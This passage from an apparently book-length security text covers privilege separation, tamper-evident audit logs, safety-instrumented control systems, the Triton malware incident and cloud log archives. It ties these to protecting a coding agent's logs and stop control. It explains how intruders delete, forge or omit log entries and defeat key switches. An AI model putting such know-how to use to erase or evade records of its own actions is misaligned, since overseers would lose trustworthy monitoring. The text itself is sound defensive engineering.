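The three audit flags separate appending, reading and controlling, as the coding agent's system needed. A login service can record each login without being able to read the log or turn logging off. Other flags protect related channels. For instance, a program without CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE cannot remove a log file's append-only mark and rewrite the file.

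The flag for reading the audit log came almost a decade after the other two. Briggs proposed it in 2014 so that services such as systemd, which manages other programs on many Linux machines, could collect audit records while write access stayed restricted. Read access is also risky, because an administrator who can read the log may discover that a security officer is investigating them. A separate flag lets the organisation withhold read access from that administrator.

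Performance monitoring tools, which help find slow code, can also expose passwords. Simple measurements, such as a count of how often the processor switched between programs, are harmless, but others capture the contents of the processor's registers or of a program's memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Perf events and tool security* warns that these contents may include sensitive data. Since Linux 5.8, released in 2020, an administrator can give such a tool the CAP_PERFMON capability without most of root's other powers.

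The same version separated out kernel tracing, in which an engineer loads a small program into the kernel to record events, such as a process opening a file. According to Morgan and Kjeldaas, in *linux/capability.h*, loading a tracing program requires both CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON. CAP_PERFMON lets the program read any part of the kernel's memory. Writing to the memory of the programs under observation requires a third, much broader flag, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, so someone with only the first two can see almost everything on the system but cannot alter it this way.

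### The cost of splitting off one flag

The history of CAP_SYSLOG shows why privileges are hard to divide late. Until 2010, privileged operations on the kernel's messages required the CAP_SYS_ADMIN flag. This was awkward for containers, which are groups of programs that run in partial isolation on a shared kernel, because a container with that flag could interfere with the whole machine's kernel messages and even clear them. *Define CAP_SYSLOG* (Hallyn, 2010) moved these operations to a new flag, which an administrator could withhold from containers without removing the other privileges of CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

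The change broke syslog-ng, a common logging program. Its programmers had followed the principle of least privilege by making it give up every flag except CAP_SYS_ADMIN, the one it needed on older kernels, before it read the kernel's messages. The new kernel required a different flag. Hallyn (2011), in *cap_syslog*, acknowledged that the change had damaged compatibility, and the kernel went back to accepting the old flag as well, with a warning.

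The warning then filled the log with technical detail and alarmed administrators who were merely running an older logging program on a newer kernel. When a developer proposed a shorter message, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux's development, objected that it no longer identified the program responsible, so nobody would know what to fix.

The performance and tracing flags, CAP_PERFMON and CAP_BPF, have had the same exception from the start. Programs with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can still do everything these two flags permit, because existing tools depend on it. An administrator benefits from the narrower flags only after replacing CAP_SYS_ADMIN on each program that has it.

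### Why CAP_SYS_ADMIN kept growing

The Linux privilege flag CAP_SYS_ADMIN permits dozens of unrelated operations, from attaching disks to changing the machine's name. Kerrisk (2012), in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, counted the places where the Linux source code checks for a privilege flag. In version 3.2, 451 of the 1,167 checks were for CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Many of those were in drivers for particular devices or in code for less common processors. Excluding that code, CAP_SYS_ADMIN still accounted for 30% of checks, up from 16% when Linux introduced the flags.

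Kerrisk blamed the overuse of CAP_SYS_ADMIN on how people develop the kernel. Many developers added features independently, and nobody had authority over which flag should protect each one. Developers found little guidance in the list of flags, but they knew that administrators would use the new feature and saw a flag with "admin" in its name. They were reluctant to create new flags because a long list is hard to administer. According to the current Linux man-pages, developers should avoid CAP_SYS_ADMIN if they possibly can, but they should also avoid creating flags with only one use, and the kernel has room for only 64.

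The guidance has not reversed the trend. In a 2019 comment in LWN's *Comments on “CAP_SYS_ADMIN”*, Kerrisk reported that the flag's share of all checks had risen from 38% to just over 45% in version 5.2. This rise suggests that a program with a specialised administrative job is increasingly likely to need the flag, although the figures count checks in source code, not how many programs hold the flag or how often they use it.

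Some readers of Kerrisk's article defended the broad flag. One who ran containers wanted new powers to go into CAP_SYS_ADMIN because everybody already treated it as equivalent to root. Adding them to narrower flags could give existing containers rights that their owners never meant to grant. Another reader argued that splitting powers among forty flags is no safer than keeping them under one if each power leads to full control.

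Both objections are reasonable, and the second affects monitoring directly. Kerrisk warned that a program with CAP_SYS_ADMIN has several ways to gain all the other flags, so withholding CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL from it does little to protect the audit log. The audit flags are useful only on programs that can run without CAP_SYS_ADMIN and the other flags that lead to root.

### Chromium's processes and their memory cost

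Dividing a web browser takes much more work than dividing OpenSSH. OpenSSH exchanges a few short messages during a login, while a browser runs code from many strangers at once and has to display the results together. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and colleagues, 2008) describes the first design of the software behind Google Chrome. A privileged browser process handles files, windows and the network, while rendering processes with few rights interpret web pages. When a user uploads a file, the browser process shows the list of files, and the rendering process gains access only to the one the user selects.

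This protected the computer from a malicious page but did not fully protect one website from another. A page can contain frames from other sites, such as an advertisement or a payment form, and early Chromium often ran these frames in the same process as the page. An attacker who took over that process could reach the data of every site running there.

Site isolation, which Google switched on for nearly all desktop users in 2018, restricts each rendering process to pages from one site. Spectre, a processor flaw that let code read other data within its own process, had made it harder to defend letting different sites share a process. Reis's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018), which announced the change, reported about 10% to 13% more memory use in practice. Phones have less memory to spare, so when Google brought the feature to Android in 2019, it initially covered only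 sites where users entered passwords, on devices with enough memory.

Compatibility limited the protection as well. Web pages have always been allowed to show images and run scripts from other sites, and blocking these would have broken much of the web. Chromium therefore lets images and scripts from other sites into a rendering process and keeps out only certain kinds of data, such as many data files that a page has no reason to load directly. Some pages also behaved slightly differently, because frames that once shared a process could no longer update their layout in a single step.

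### Adapting existing programs to Capsicum

Chromium's programmers also had to build a different sandbox for each operating system. Watson, Anderson and colleagues (2010) proposed a simpler foundation in *Capsicum*, which added real capabilities to FreeBSD, another Unix system. An open file can carry a list of permitted operations, so a program might receive a log file that it can add to but not read. A program can also permanently enter capability mode, where it cannot open files by name and can use only what it already holds or what another process passes to it.

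The work needed to adapt a program to capability mode depends on when the program opens files and other resources. The network tool tcpdump opens its packet source once and then interprets the packets, so making it enter capability mode between the two steps took very few lines of code. But tcpdump also translates network addresses into names, which involves reading settings and contacting a name server, and this stopped working until the team gave it another way to look names up. The compression program gzip opens one file after another, so it needed a second process to do the compression while the first continued to open files.

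Chromium needed only about 100 lines of code, few for its size, because its programmers had already divided it into parts. Most of the work of separating a program is finding which parts need which rights and giving them a clean way to communicate. An operating system can make it easy to enforce the separation, but someone who knows the program still has to do the rest. Provos and colleagues found that having to define the boundaries left OpenSSH's code better organised and easier to audit.

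### When the privileged part obeys a harmful request

In every divided program, the unprivileged part sends requests to the privileged part through an interface, and an attacker who controls the unprivileged part can use that interface too. One danger is that a malformed request triggers a bug in the privileged part. OpenSSH reduces this danger by checking requests strictly and allowing only a few types.

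A well-formed request is harder to refuse because the privileged process checks the form and order of requests, not their purpose. In a browser, a rendering process may request to send data to the site whose page it is showing. The browser process can check that the destination is allowed, but it cannot easily check whether the user meant to send the data. After a login, OpenSSH's child process has all of the user's rights, so an attacker who controls it can delete the user's files without making any request to the privileged process.

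The coding agent has the same weakness. If its tool runner enforces a policy that lets the agent delete files in a project folder, it will carry out a request to delete the only copy of a customer's data there, because the request has the right form, comes from the right component and names a permitted place.

A designer can limit the damage by narrowing what each request allows. OpenSSH's child process can request a signature but not the private key. A logging component can likewise limit other components to adding entries.

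## Logs that the logged program cannot rewrite, 1997 onward

A logging component that accepts only additions protects old entries as long as every change to the file must go through it. An intruder who takes over the whole machine can edit the file directly. The earlier entries usually matter most to the intruder, because they show how the break-in happened. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, observe that an experienced attacker often targets the logging system first.

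Someone who controls the operating system can bypass file permissions and delete a log. Cryptography cannot prevent the deletion, but it can make the log tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect any later change.

### Forward integrity

In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee of the University of California, San Diego, defined a goal for logs, which they called forward integrity. A log has forward integrity if an intruder who takes over the machine and learns every secret it holds still cannot change entries from before the takeover without detection.

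The usual way to detect changes to a message is a message authentication code, a short value that a program computes from the message and a secret key. The key is needed both to check a message, by recomputing its code, and to produce a valid code for a different message. But if a machine uses one key for its whole log, an intruder who finds the key can edit old entries and compute new codes for them.

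Bellare and Yee proposed changing the key at intervals with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The machine applies the function to the current key to get the next one, then erases the current key. An intruder who breaks in can compute future keys but not past ones.

Forward integrity does not protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then has the current key and can make the machine log anything.

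### A key that changes after every entry

In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey combined changing keys with a chain that links the entries. A journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, followed in 1999. Their scheme has a logging machine, which an intruder may take over, and a trusted machine, which the logging machine contacts only occasionally. One of their examples is an electronic wallet that sometimes connects to a bank's computer. If the connection were fast, reliable and permanent, the wallet could just send each entry to the bank, and the scheme would be unnecessary.

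To start a log, the logging machine generates a random key, A₀, encrypts it, and sends it to the trusted machine, which confirms receipt. Without this exchange, an intruder could delete the whole log and claim it was never started.

The scheme relies on hashes. A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a one-way function computes from data of any length, and finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible. When the logging machine adds entry number j, it has the current key Aⱼ, the data Dⱼ and a label Wⱼ for the type of entry, such as a login. It then takes five steps:

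1. It computes an encryption key, Kⱼ = hash("Encryption Key", Wⱼ, Aⱼ), and encrypts the data with it.
2. It extends the chain by computing Yⱼ = hash(Yⱼ₋₁, encrypted Dⱼ, Wⱼ). Each chain value therefore depends on all the entries so far.
3. It computes Zⱼ, the message authentication code of Yⱼ under the key Aⱼ.
4. It writes Wⱼ, the encrypted data, Yⱼ and Zⱼ to the log.
5. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = hash("Increment Hash", Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ and Kⱼ.

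The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute every later key and check every entry. The logging machine must erase every copy of its old keys, because an intruder who found A₁ in a backup could forge everything from entry 1 onward.

### A takeover after the second entry

Suppose entry 1 records a login from an unknown address and entry 2 records a change to the permission policy. An intruder then takes over the machine and finds both entries and the key A₃, which does not reveal A₁ or A₂. The table shows what happens if the trusted machine later recomputes every key, chain value and authentication code.

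| Intruder's action | What the trusted machine finds | Detected? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes entry 1 or entry 2 | The entry no longer matches its chain value or its code | Yes |
| Deletes entry 1 and keeps entry 2 | Y₂ does not follow from what comes before it | Yes |
| Replaces entry 2 with a new entry | The new entry has no valid code under A₂ | Yes |
| Deletes entry 2 and adds nothing | A valid log with one entry | Only if it knows that there was a second entry |
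| Adds a false entry 3 | A valid entry | No |
| Leaves later events out of the log | A valid log | No |

If the intruder takes over the machine before it has finished step 5 for entry 2, the intruder also gets A₂ and can rewrite that entry.

Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted machine to notice deleted entries at the next contact. Ma and Tsudik argued that it could miss deletions at the end of the log, because it may not know how many entries to expect. An intruder who deletes the last entries cannot replace them with valid ones, so the log can never grow again, and the trusted machine may notice this. But the log of a machine that is quiet or has crashed looks the same.

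The original scheme partly protects against deletion of a log's last entries by closing each log with a final entry and then erasing the key. After that, nobody can remove the last entries unnoticed, because the closing entry would be missing and an intruder could not forge another. While a log is still open, writing entries at a fixed rate would reveal that the latest ones were missing. Ma and Tsudik consider this wasteful, since most systems write an entry only when something happens.

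They also found a weakness in how readers check a log that is still on the logging machine. In Schneier and Kelsey's procedure, an auditor recomputes the chain and sends only the last chain value and its code to the trusted machine. A correct code guarantees the earlier entries only if the logging machine was uncompromised when it computed the code, but Schneier and Kelsey reasoned that a correct code on any chain value was enough. In the example, an intruder could alter entry 2, recompute the chain and add a third entry with a valid code under A₃. The code on entry 2 would then be wrong, but the procedure doesn't check it.

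If the log is encrypted, an auditor who decrypts entry 2 will probably find gibberish, because the intruder did not have K₂. In a plain-text log, the alteration remains hidden until the trusted machine receives the entries and checks every code.

Ma and Tsudik address both weaknesses by combining the codes of all the entries into one running code and erasing the individual ones. An intruder cannot remove the last entry's contribution from the combined code, so deleting that entry makes the check fail. However, an auditor who wants to check a single entry has to verify the whole log. Keeping the individual codes as well would allow separate checks, but would require extra protection to stop an intruder from building a valid combined code for a shortened log. Axoflow's *The secure-logging manual page* describes working software with a similar safeguard. The program repeatedly applies an authentication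 code to the complete log archive and stores the result in a separate file.

### Letting a reader decrypt only some entries

Schneier and Kelsey's scheme also limits what each reader can see. An auditor who wants to read entry 2 sends its number and type to the trusted machine. If the auditor is allowed to read entries of that type, the trusted machine computes the key K₂ from the type and A₂, then sends K₂ back. An auditor who lies about the type receives a useless key, because the type is part of the calculation. The auditor never receives A₂, so they can read the entry but cannot forge a new code for it.

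This kind of access would suit the coding agent that needed to read its own log while debugging. The trusted machine could give it the keys for entries about builds and withhold those for entries about other users' sessions. Someone would still have to choose the entry types carefully, since a build's output may contain a password.

The trusted machine is very valuable to an attacker because it holds A₀ for every log, and anyone who obtains A₀ can read that log and forge valid entries. It also has to be available whenever an auditor wants to check something. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography, in which a private key signs each entry and a public key checks the signature, so an auditor can verify entries without a secret key or a trusted server. According to Ma and Tsudik, this also prevents an intruder from altering entry 2 undetected, but the intruder can still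 remove entries from the end.

Schneier and Kelsey suggested spreading trust across several logging machines. Two machines exchange their latest chain values, and each records the other's value in its own log. If an intruder later rewrites old entries in one machine's log, that log will conflict with the values recorded on other machines. A bank could use these links between electronic wallets to reconstruct fraudulent payments and trace the tampered-with wallet.

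### Logs as trees

A hash chain is slow to check because an auditor cannot skip entries. Proving that a randomly chosen entry belongs to a log of 80 million entries would take 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes, according to *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009).

Crosby and Wallach also dropped the assumption that the logging machine can be trusted until an intruder breaks in. A company that runs its own log server may want to rewrite its records from the start, so they treated the server as untrusted throughout and had outside auditors demand proofs from it. They still trusted the programs that send events to the server, but only while those programs are adding an event.

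Their log is a tree of hashes. With eight entries, the server hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs to get four, combines those to get two, and combines the last two into a single root that depends on every entry. The server signs and publishes the new root each time it adds an entry, and so commits itself to the whole log up to that point.

To prove that entry 3 is present, the server sends the entry and three hashes: that of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn and compares the outcome with the published root. Doubling the log to sixteen entries adds one level to the tree, so the proof needs one more hash. The size of a proof therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, and a tree for 80 million entries has 27 levels.

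The server must also prove that it hasn't replaced an old log with a different one. Suppose an auditor has the root from when the log contained four entries. That root is now the hash of the left half of the eight-entry tree, so the server sends the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines it with the old root and should get the new root. If the server had changed one of the first four entries, the result would not match the new root. If the old log ended partway through a branch, the server has to send a few more hashes.

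Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on 80 million events, which they made by replaying four million real events from their department's servers twenty times. These were their main measurements on a 2.4 GHz desktop processor:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| New entries per second, signing each root | 1,750 |
| New entries per second, with signing done elsewhere | 10,500 |
| Average proof for an entry anywhere in the log | 3,100 bytes |
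| Proofs per second for recent entries held in memory | 8,600 |
| Proofs per second for entries anywhere in the log | 32 |
| Original log | 14.0 GB |
| Additional space for the tree | 13.6 GB |

Signing took 83% of the processor time for a new entry, so maintaining the tree took little of it. The department's servers produced only about ten events per second, far below the prototype's limit. Reading old entries was slow because the log no longer fitted in memory and the disk had to search for each one. Faster storage would speed this up. The tree also nearly doubled the space required, although part of the increase came from extra labels that let auditors search the log.

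The proofs protect the log only if someone asks for them. A server that knows nobody will check a root can change the entries under it. Crosby and Wallach therefore required programs that add entries to pass the signed root to auditors immediately, and at least one auditor must be honest. An auditor can save work by checking a random sample of roots, since a server that often tampers with its log will almost certainly fail a check eventually. *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014) describes a working use of these trees in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

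### Append-only files, log servers and write-once discs

An organisation can protect a log without these calculations, for example by marking the file as append-only. This is free, but an intruder who has permission to remove the mark can still rewrite the file.

Sending log entries to a separate server puts them out of an intruder's reach, unless the intruder breaks into the server too. A machine at higher risk should send its entries more often. Schneier and Kelsey say that one that might be taken over every minute should send them at least once or twice a minute. When the server is unavailable, new entries wait on the logging machine, and a hash chain can protect them until the connection returns. The organisation also has to trust whoever runs the server, which is a problem if that party is involved in a dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) raises this objection to Amazon's protected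 cloud logs.

Write-once storage physically prevents changes. The guidance reproduced by myctrl.tools accepts recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs as write-once media. It does not accept rewritable discs, or tapes and USB drives with a write-protection switch, because someone can turn the protection off. The requirement to use write-once media does not cover records not yet written to the log, so an intruder may still be able to change those. Crosby and Wallach objected that commercial write-only appliances are secure only if they operate correctly, whereas a log server that uses their tree must prove its behaviour.

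These measures correspond to enhancements of AU-9, NIST's control for protecting audit information. The current version of the basic control also requires an organisation to alert named people when it detects unauthorised access, modification or deletion. Open Security Architecture lists seven enhancements, including AU-9(4) and AU-9(6), the limits on privileged users that also applied to the coding agent's operator console. The other five are:

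- AU-9(1) requires hardware-enforced, write-once media.
- AU-9(2) requires storage on a physically different system or component.
- AU-9(3) requires cryptographic protection of the log's integrity.
- AU-9(5) requires two people to approve certain operations, such as deleting records.
- AU-9(7) requires storage on a component with a different operating system.

NIST expects separate storage and cryptographic protection for logs on systems where a failure would do the most harm, but it leaves write-once media optional even there. This seems sensible, because a server can receive millions of entries over a network, while somebody has to load and store write-once discs.

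### Costs of correction and deletion

The five methods make different demands on the people who run them:

| Method | What it relies on | Extra storage | Keys to manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only file | No intruder can remove the mark | None | None |
| Separate log server | The server, its administrators and the connection | A second copy | Keys for the connection |
| Write-once discs | The recorder and the people who store the discs | A copy on discs that nobody can reuse | None |
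| Chain with changing keys | An honest machine until the takeover, and a secret A₀ | 64 bytes per entry | One starting key per log |
| Hash tree | At least one honest auditor who checks the log | Nearly the size of the log in the 2009 test | The log server's signing key |

Ma and Tsudik estimate that one hash and one authentication code, at 256 bits each, take up 64 bytes per log entry. This is little for an ordinary computer, since 80 million entries would need about 5 GB, but it can be too much for a sensor or a medical implant.

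With every method, an engineer who finds a wrong entry has to add a second entry to correct it, and later readers have to find both. This was already true of Clark and Wilson's append-only log. Overwriting the wrong entry would be more convenient, but then a reader could not tell a correction from a falsification.

Deleting personal data is harder because a correction leaves the original in place. A customer may have a legal right to have an address erased, and the log may hold that address in thousands of entries. An administrator can delete those entries from a log server or an append-only file, but has to use the same rights that an intruder would want. If the log is on a write-once disc, someone has to copy everything else to a new disc and destroy the old one.

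Deleting an entry's data from a hash chain leaves a gap that looks the same as tampering, so the organisation needs a separate, trustworthy record of authorised deletions. Destroying the key, which is how many systems erase encrypted data, does not work here while the trusted machine keeps A₀, because that machine can recompute the key of every entry.

Crosby and Wallach's tree allows what they call safe deletion. Each entry has labels, such as a mark for entries that the server must keep, and the tree combines these labels at every level. The server can then replace a branch with a short stub and prove from the stub's labels that the branch contained nothing it had to keep. In one test on four million events, keeping only the entries from one machine removed 98.08% of the events and 95.1% of the nodes in the tree.

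The rules for combining labels have to be fixed when the log starts, so a server cannot easily delete entries for a reason that nobody foresaw. Auditors also have to finish any checks that involve a part of the log before the server deletes it, because the server cannot produce the proofs afterward. The remaining hash may still reveal information about what was deleted. If a stub replaces a single short entry, someone can guess the entry's contents, hash the guess and compare the two hashes.

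### Events that never reach the log

Every method so far protects entries that already exist. Travis H. (2006), in *Interesting bit of a quote*, quotes Kelsey's warning that cryptographic logs work only if the machine does not falsify entries as it writes them. Even then, the machine can omit events, and the checks may not reveal the omissions.

Overload is a common reason for lost log data. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, tested several systems that record what programs ask the Linux kernel to do. Under heavy load, the existing systems lost 31% to 98% of their log data, while Nitro, the team's own design, lost almost none. The team designed the comparison and had an interest in the result, but losses this large are hard to dismiss. Jing's ledger had a similar problem on a smaller scale.

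If a system drops an event before computing its authentication code, the log is incomplete but still passes verification. Verification fails if the system drops the entry afterwards, and the auditor then has to work out whether overload or an intruder caused the loss.

Another problem is that many systems queue events and write them to disk later, so an intruder who gains control quickly enough may be able to alter the queue. Newer systems avoid this by computing the code inside the kernel as soon as the event occurs, but this slows the machine down. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, one such system, QuickLog2, used between 15.9% and 895.1% as much processor time as the programs it was recording. It also kept a single combined code for each batch of entries, so a failed check did not show which entry was wrong. An older system, KennyLoggings, gives each entry its own code, which takes 5% more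 storage and 40% more running time.

As a compromise, Nitro keeps one running code in memory and periodically saves an encrypted copy to the log, so an auditor can narrow down where a change occurred. Without encryption, an intruder could delete the latest entries and put back an older code that matches the shortened log.

Faster logging does not help with events that an intruder keeps out of the log after taking over the machine. Schneier and Kelsey warned that a careful intruder might record a fake attack several hours after the real one. The log would pass every check, but an investigator who trusted it would get the time of the takeover wrong and might restore the machine from a backup that the intruder had already altered. The investigator would need a record from another source to find the right time, such as the network equipment that carried the intruder's connection.

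## Control interfaces in industrial plants and cloud services since 2004

Designers of chemical plants put much of their effort into protecting a control channel, the equipment that shuts the process down. They do this because a protected log helps investigators only after an accident, when people may already have died.

### Two controllers for one process

A plant's ordinary controller, called the basic process control system, keeps temperatures, pressures and flows near their targets. A second system, the safety instrumented system, consists of sensors, a computer called a logic solver, and valves or switches. It does nothing visible most of the time, but when a reading passes a set limit, it brings the process to a safe state, usually by stopping it.

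IEC 61511 is an international standard for these safety systems. Its first edition (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2003) let designers either build the ordinary controller to the same standard as the safety system or keep the two separate enough that the ordinary controller could not compromise the safety functions. According to a note on equipment that mixes safety functions with others, adequate independence means that neither a failure of the other functions nor "programming access" to them can cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. The rule therefore covers software changes made by people as well as equipment failures.

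One reason to keep the safety controller independent of the ordinary controller is that a shared fault can disable both. An ordinary controller that does not meet the standard can only be credited with a risk reduction factor of less than 10, so designers have to assume that it fails to stop more than one dangerous event in ten. Suppose, for simplicity, that it misses exactly one in ten and the safety controller misses one in a hundred. If the failures are independent, one event in a thousand gets past both. But if the controllers share a part whose faults disable both in one event out of 200, both will fail at least five times as often, and improving the safety controller would not prevent those shared failures.

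The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group, adds a reason for separating control and safety systems that is unrelated to accidents. Engineers change the ordinary controller far more often than the safety system. Restricting access usually reduces flexibility, but this separation lets them make those changes without disturbing equipment that has already been checked.

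The guidance describes four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the two systems share | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing | Two sets of equipment and tools |
| Interfaced | A simple data link | As above, plus the link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes an engineering workstation | Firewalls, and access protection on the workstation |
| Common | The logic solver itself | Showing that the two are still independent |

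In 2017 the association called the air gap a legacy concept. Integrated systems were becoming more common, but the association warned that security risks rise with integration. It also recommended separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate teams, because one engineer who misunderstands the process can make the same mistake in both controllers.

### Who may write to the safety controller

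Complete isolation is rarely practical, because operators need to see what the safety system is doing and engineers need to test it. IEC 61511 therefore restricts writing to the safety system more than reading from it. The operator's screen shows whether the safety system has acted and whether anyone has bypassed part of it, but its design must prevent changes to the safety program. If the ordinary controller has to send data to the safety system, such as which recipe a batch process is using, the designer can allow it to write only to particular variables.

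Engineers change the program through a separate maintenance interface, which must not also serve as the operator's screen. This interface is the only way to switch write access on or off. Some plants may need to disconnect it during normal operation.

An engineer who wants to test a pressure sensor while the plant is running may have to bypass it so that it can't trigger a shutdown. The standard requires a key lock or password on the bypass switch and some way of alerting the operator, and it recommends that alarms and manual shutdown keep working. It also warns that if people select bypasses on the ordinary controller, a fault there could stop the safety system from acting. In that case the ordinary controller becomes safety equipment too, and the benefit of separating the two systems is lost.

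After stopping the process, the safety system must normally keep it stopped until someone triggers a reset. The standard also normally requires a manual stop, such as an emergency button, that does not depend on the logic solver. The coding agent's stop control needs both properties, because a stop signal that expires after a minute, or works only if the tool runner is running properly, would fail when the engineer most needs it.

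The 2003 text lets a plant choose a logic solver for certain medium-integrity functions because the solver has a good record elsewhere, but an assessor must first confirm, among other things, that it uses neither artificial intelligence nor dynamic reconfiguration. The concern has returned now that companies are adding AI to industrial equipment. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from late 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate, lists safety-process bypasses as one of the risks.

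### The key switch in the Triton incident

In 2017, malware called Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) dates its use to June and August of that year. The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute.

The controllers, made by Schneider Electric, have a physical key switch on the front. A controller accepts changes to its program when the switch is set to PROGRAM and is supposed to refuse them when it is set to RUN. Write access to this control channel should therefore require a person at the cabinet with a key.

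The security company Dragos found that the key at this plant had been left in PROGRAM, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* (2017). Dragos also found that the safety system was connected to the plant's operations network, against recommended practice. Two boundaries had therefore failed before any software flaw mattered. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from the US government's industrial security team, confirms that the malware could install its payload only with the key in the PROGRAM position.

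The controller had flaws as well. Schneider Electric said in December 2017 that the malware did not rely on any inherent vulnerability in its product, but the later advisory lists two memory-handling errors in the controller. According to an ICS-CERT analysis quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2018), a compromised controller would accept changes with the key in any position, including RUN. Turning the key back afterwards would not have restored the protection. The key's protection evidently depended on the controller's software, which lacked the tamper-proofing that Anderson had required.

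The plant survived because its controllers failed safely. Each controller has redundant processors that compare their programs, and several controllers shut the process down when a comparison failed. The FBI attributes the mismatch to bugs in the malware, so the plant was also lucky. A Schneider Electric director said that without the shutdown the malware could have stayed there for years.

Separation still limited the danger. A safety system does not run the process, so damaging it does not disrupt a process that is working correctly. An attacker would also have had to interfere with the process itself. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) quotes ICS-CERT's warning that the damage could be severe if other malware did this at the same time.

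The official recommendations address each boundary:

| Boundary | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Between the safety network and everything else | Isolate the network, and connect engineering workstations to no other |
| Around data leaving the safety system | Use a one-way gateway |
| At the key switch | Never leave it in PROGRAM; require approval for changes of position; audit the keys |
| Between the switch and the operator | Show an alarm whenever the key is in PROGRAM |
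| Around the controllers | Lock the cabinets |

A one-way gateway lets data leave the safety system but not enter it, so a monitoring channel cannot be used for control. The alarm is cheaper and would probably have helped most here, because it reports an open boundary while there is still time to close it.

After the August attack, the intruders went back to a file server to find out how the plant had responded. The plant's account of the incident had become a monitoring channel, and the plant needed to restrict who could read it.

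Operators were still getting the same advice in 2026, when CISA warned users of another manufacturer's controllers to put the physical switch in the run position, according to Automation World's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target U.S. Industrial Control Systems*. In December 2026, Industrial Cyber Brief's *CyberAv3ngers now target safety controls on exposed controllers at water and energy* reported that the research team Unit 42 had found that one group had moved from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls.

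### Administrative interfaces and log accounts in the cloud

When a company rents computers from a cloud provider, its administrators create servers, change permissions and switch logging on or off by sending requests to the provider over the internet, so the company can't restrict access to these functions by locking a cabinet. Cloud engineers call this administrative interface the control plane, and they call the interface through which programs read and write ordinary data the data plane.

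An online shop's program, for example, has to look up products and store orders. These are data-plane operations, so the program can run without any right to change permissions or logging. The separation is rarely perfect. If the program starts extra servers at busy times, it needs a control-plane right, and the company has to limit that right so that the program cannot start a server with more access than the program itself has.

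Providers also let customers divide what they rent into accounts, which Google calls projects and Microsoft calls subscriptions. An administrator of one account has no rights in another unless somebody grants them, so the company can send the shop's logs to an archive account run by a small security team. The shop's account can deliver entries but not change or delete them, so an intruder with full rights there still cannot erase entries that have arrived. The archive account is the separate log server that AU-9 describes. Some providers add a retention lock that works like write-once storage.

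An intruder with those rights might still switch off logging at the source. To prevent this, the company sets an organisation-level rule that stops anyone in the shop's account, including its administrators, from turning off the log. Administrators of the whole organisation can lift that rule, so their few identities most need protection.

The main ongoing burden is on people's time. For example, a developer investigating a failed order at night needs read access in a second account, and someone has to decide whether to grant it and remember to withdraw it.

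### Emergency access

Narrow permissions cannot cover every failure. If the service that checks employees' identities breaks down, the people who could repair it may be unable to log in. Companies therefore keep an emergency account with very broad permissions, often called break-glass access after fire alarms kept behind glass. Hospitals similarly let a doctor open any patient's record in an emergency and then review the access.

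Such an identity needs several properties to be safe:

- Its password or key must work when the normal login service does not.
- Its use alerts people other than the person using it.
- Its rights expire, or somebody changes the password afterwards.
- It cannot alter the log archive, however broad its other rights are.

The most important restriction on an account with broad access is that it cannot alter the archive that records its use, because a company accepts broad access only in exchange for a reliable record. Designers often want to omit this restriction in case the archive itself needs repair. A separate identity for the archive, held by different people, allows repairs without giving one person both kinds of access.

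The key switch at the Triton plant gave broad access meant for occasional use, but somebody turned it on and never turned it off. With an alarm and an expiry time, forgetting the key would have caused only a few hours of inconvenience.

### Permissions inferred from past use

As Lampson observed in *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), excess access goes unnoticed until an audit or an obvious attack, so permissions tend to accumulate. It is hard to say how many go unused, because the published estimates come mainly from companies that sell tools for removing unused permissions.

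These tools read the log to find which operations a program performed over some period, often 90 days, and write a policy that allows only those. This is attractive because nobody has to understand the program, but the operations it performed in that period are not always exactly the ones it needs.

Suppose that the program needs a certain operation on any given day with probability 1/365, independently of other days. The chance that the operation is missing from a record of *n* days is (364/365)ⁿ:

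| Length of record | Chance that the operation is missing |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 78% |
| 180 days | 61% |
| 1 year | 37% |
| 2 years | 13% |
| 3 years | 5% |

With a 90-day record, the new policy will probably refuse the operation when the program next needs it. The chance that the operation is missing from the record and then needed within the next 90 days is 0.78 × 0.22, or about 17%. A program with ten such operations, all independent, would lose about eight on average and have about a one in four million chance of keeping all ten.

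Real operations don't follow this model exactly. A job that runs on the same date every year is missing from about 75% of 90-day records but appears in every full-year record. Even a full-year record can miss emergency tasks, such as restoring a backup or replacing a stolen key, because they may not happen for years. The refusal then comes during the emergency, when it does the most harm.

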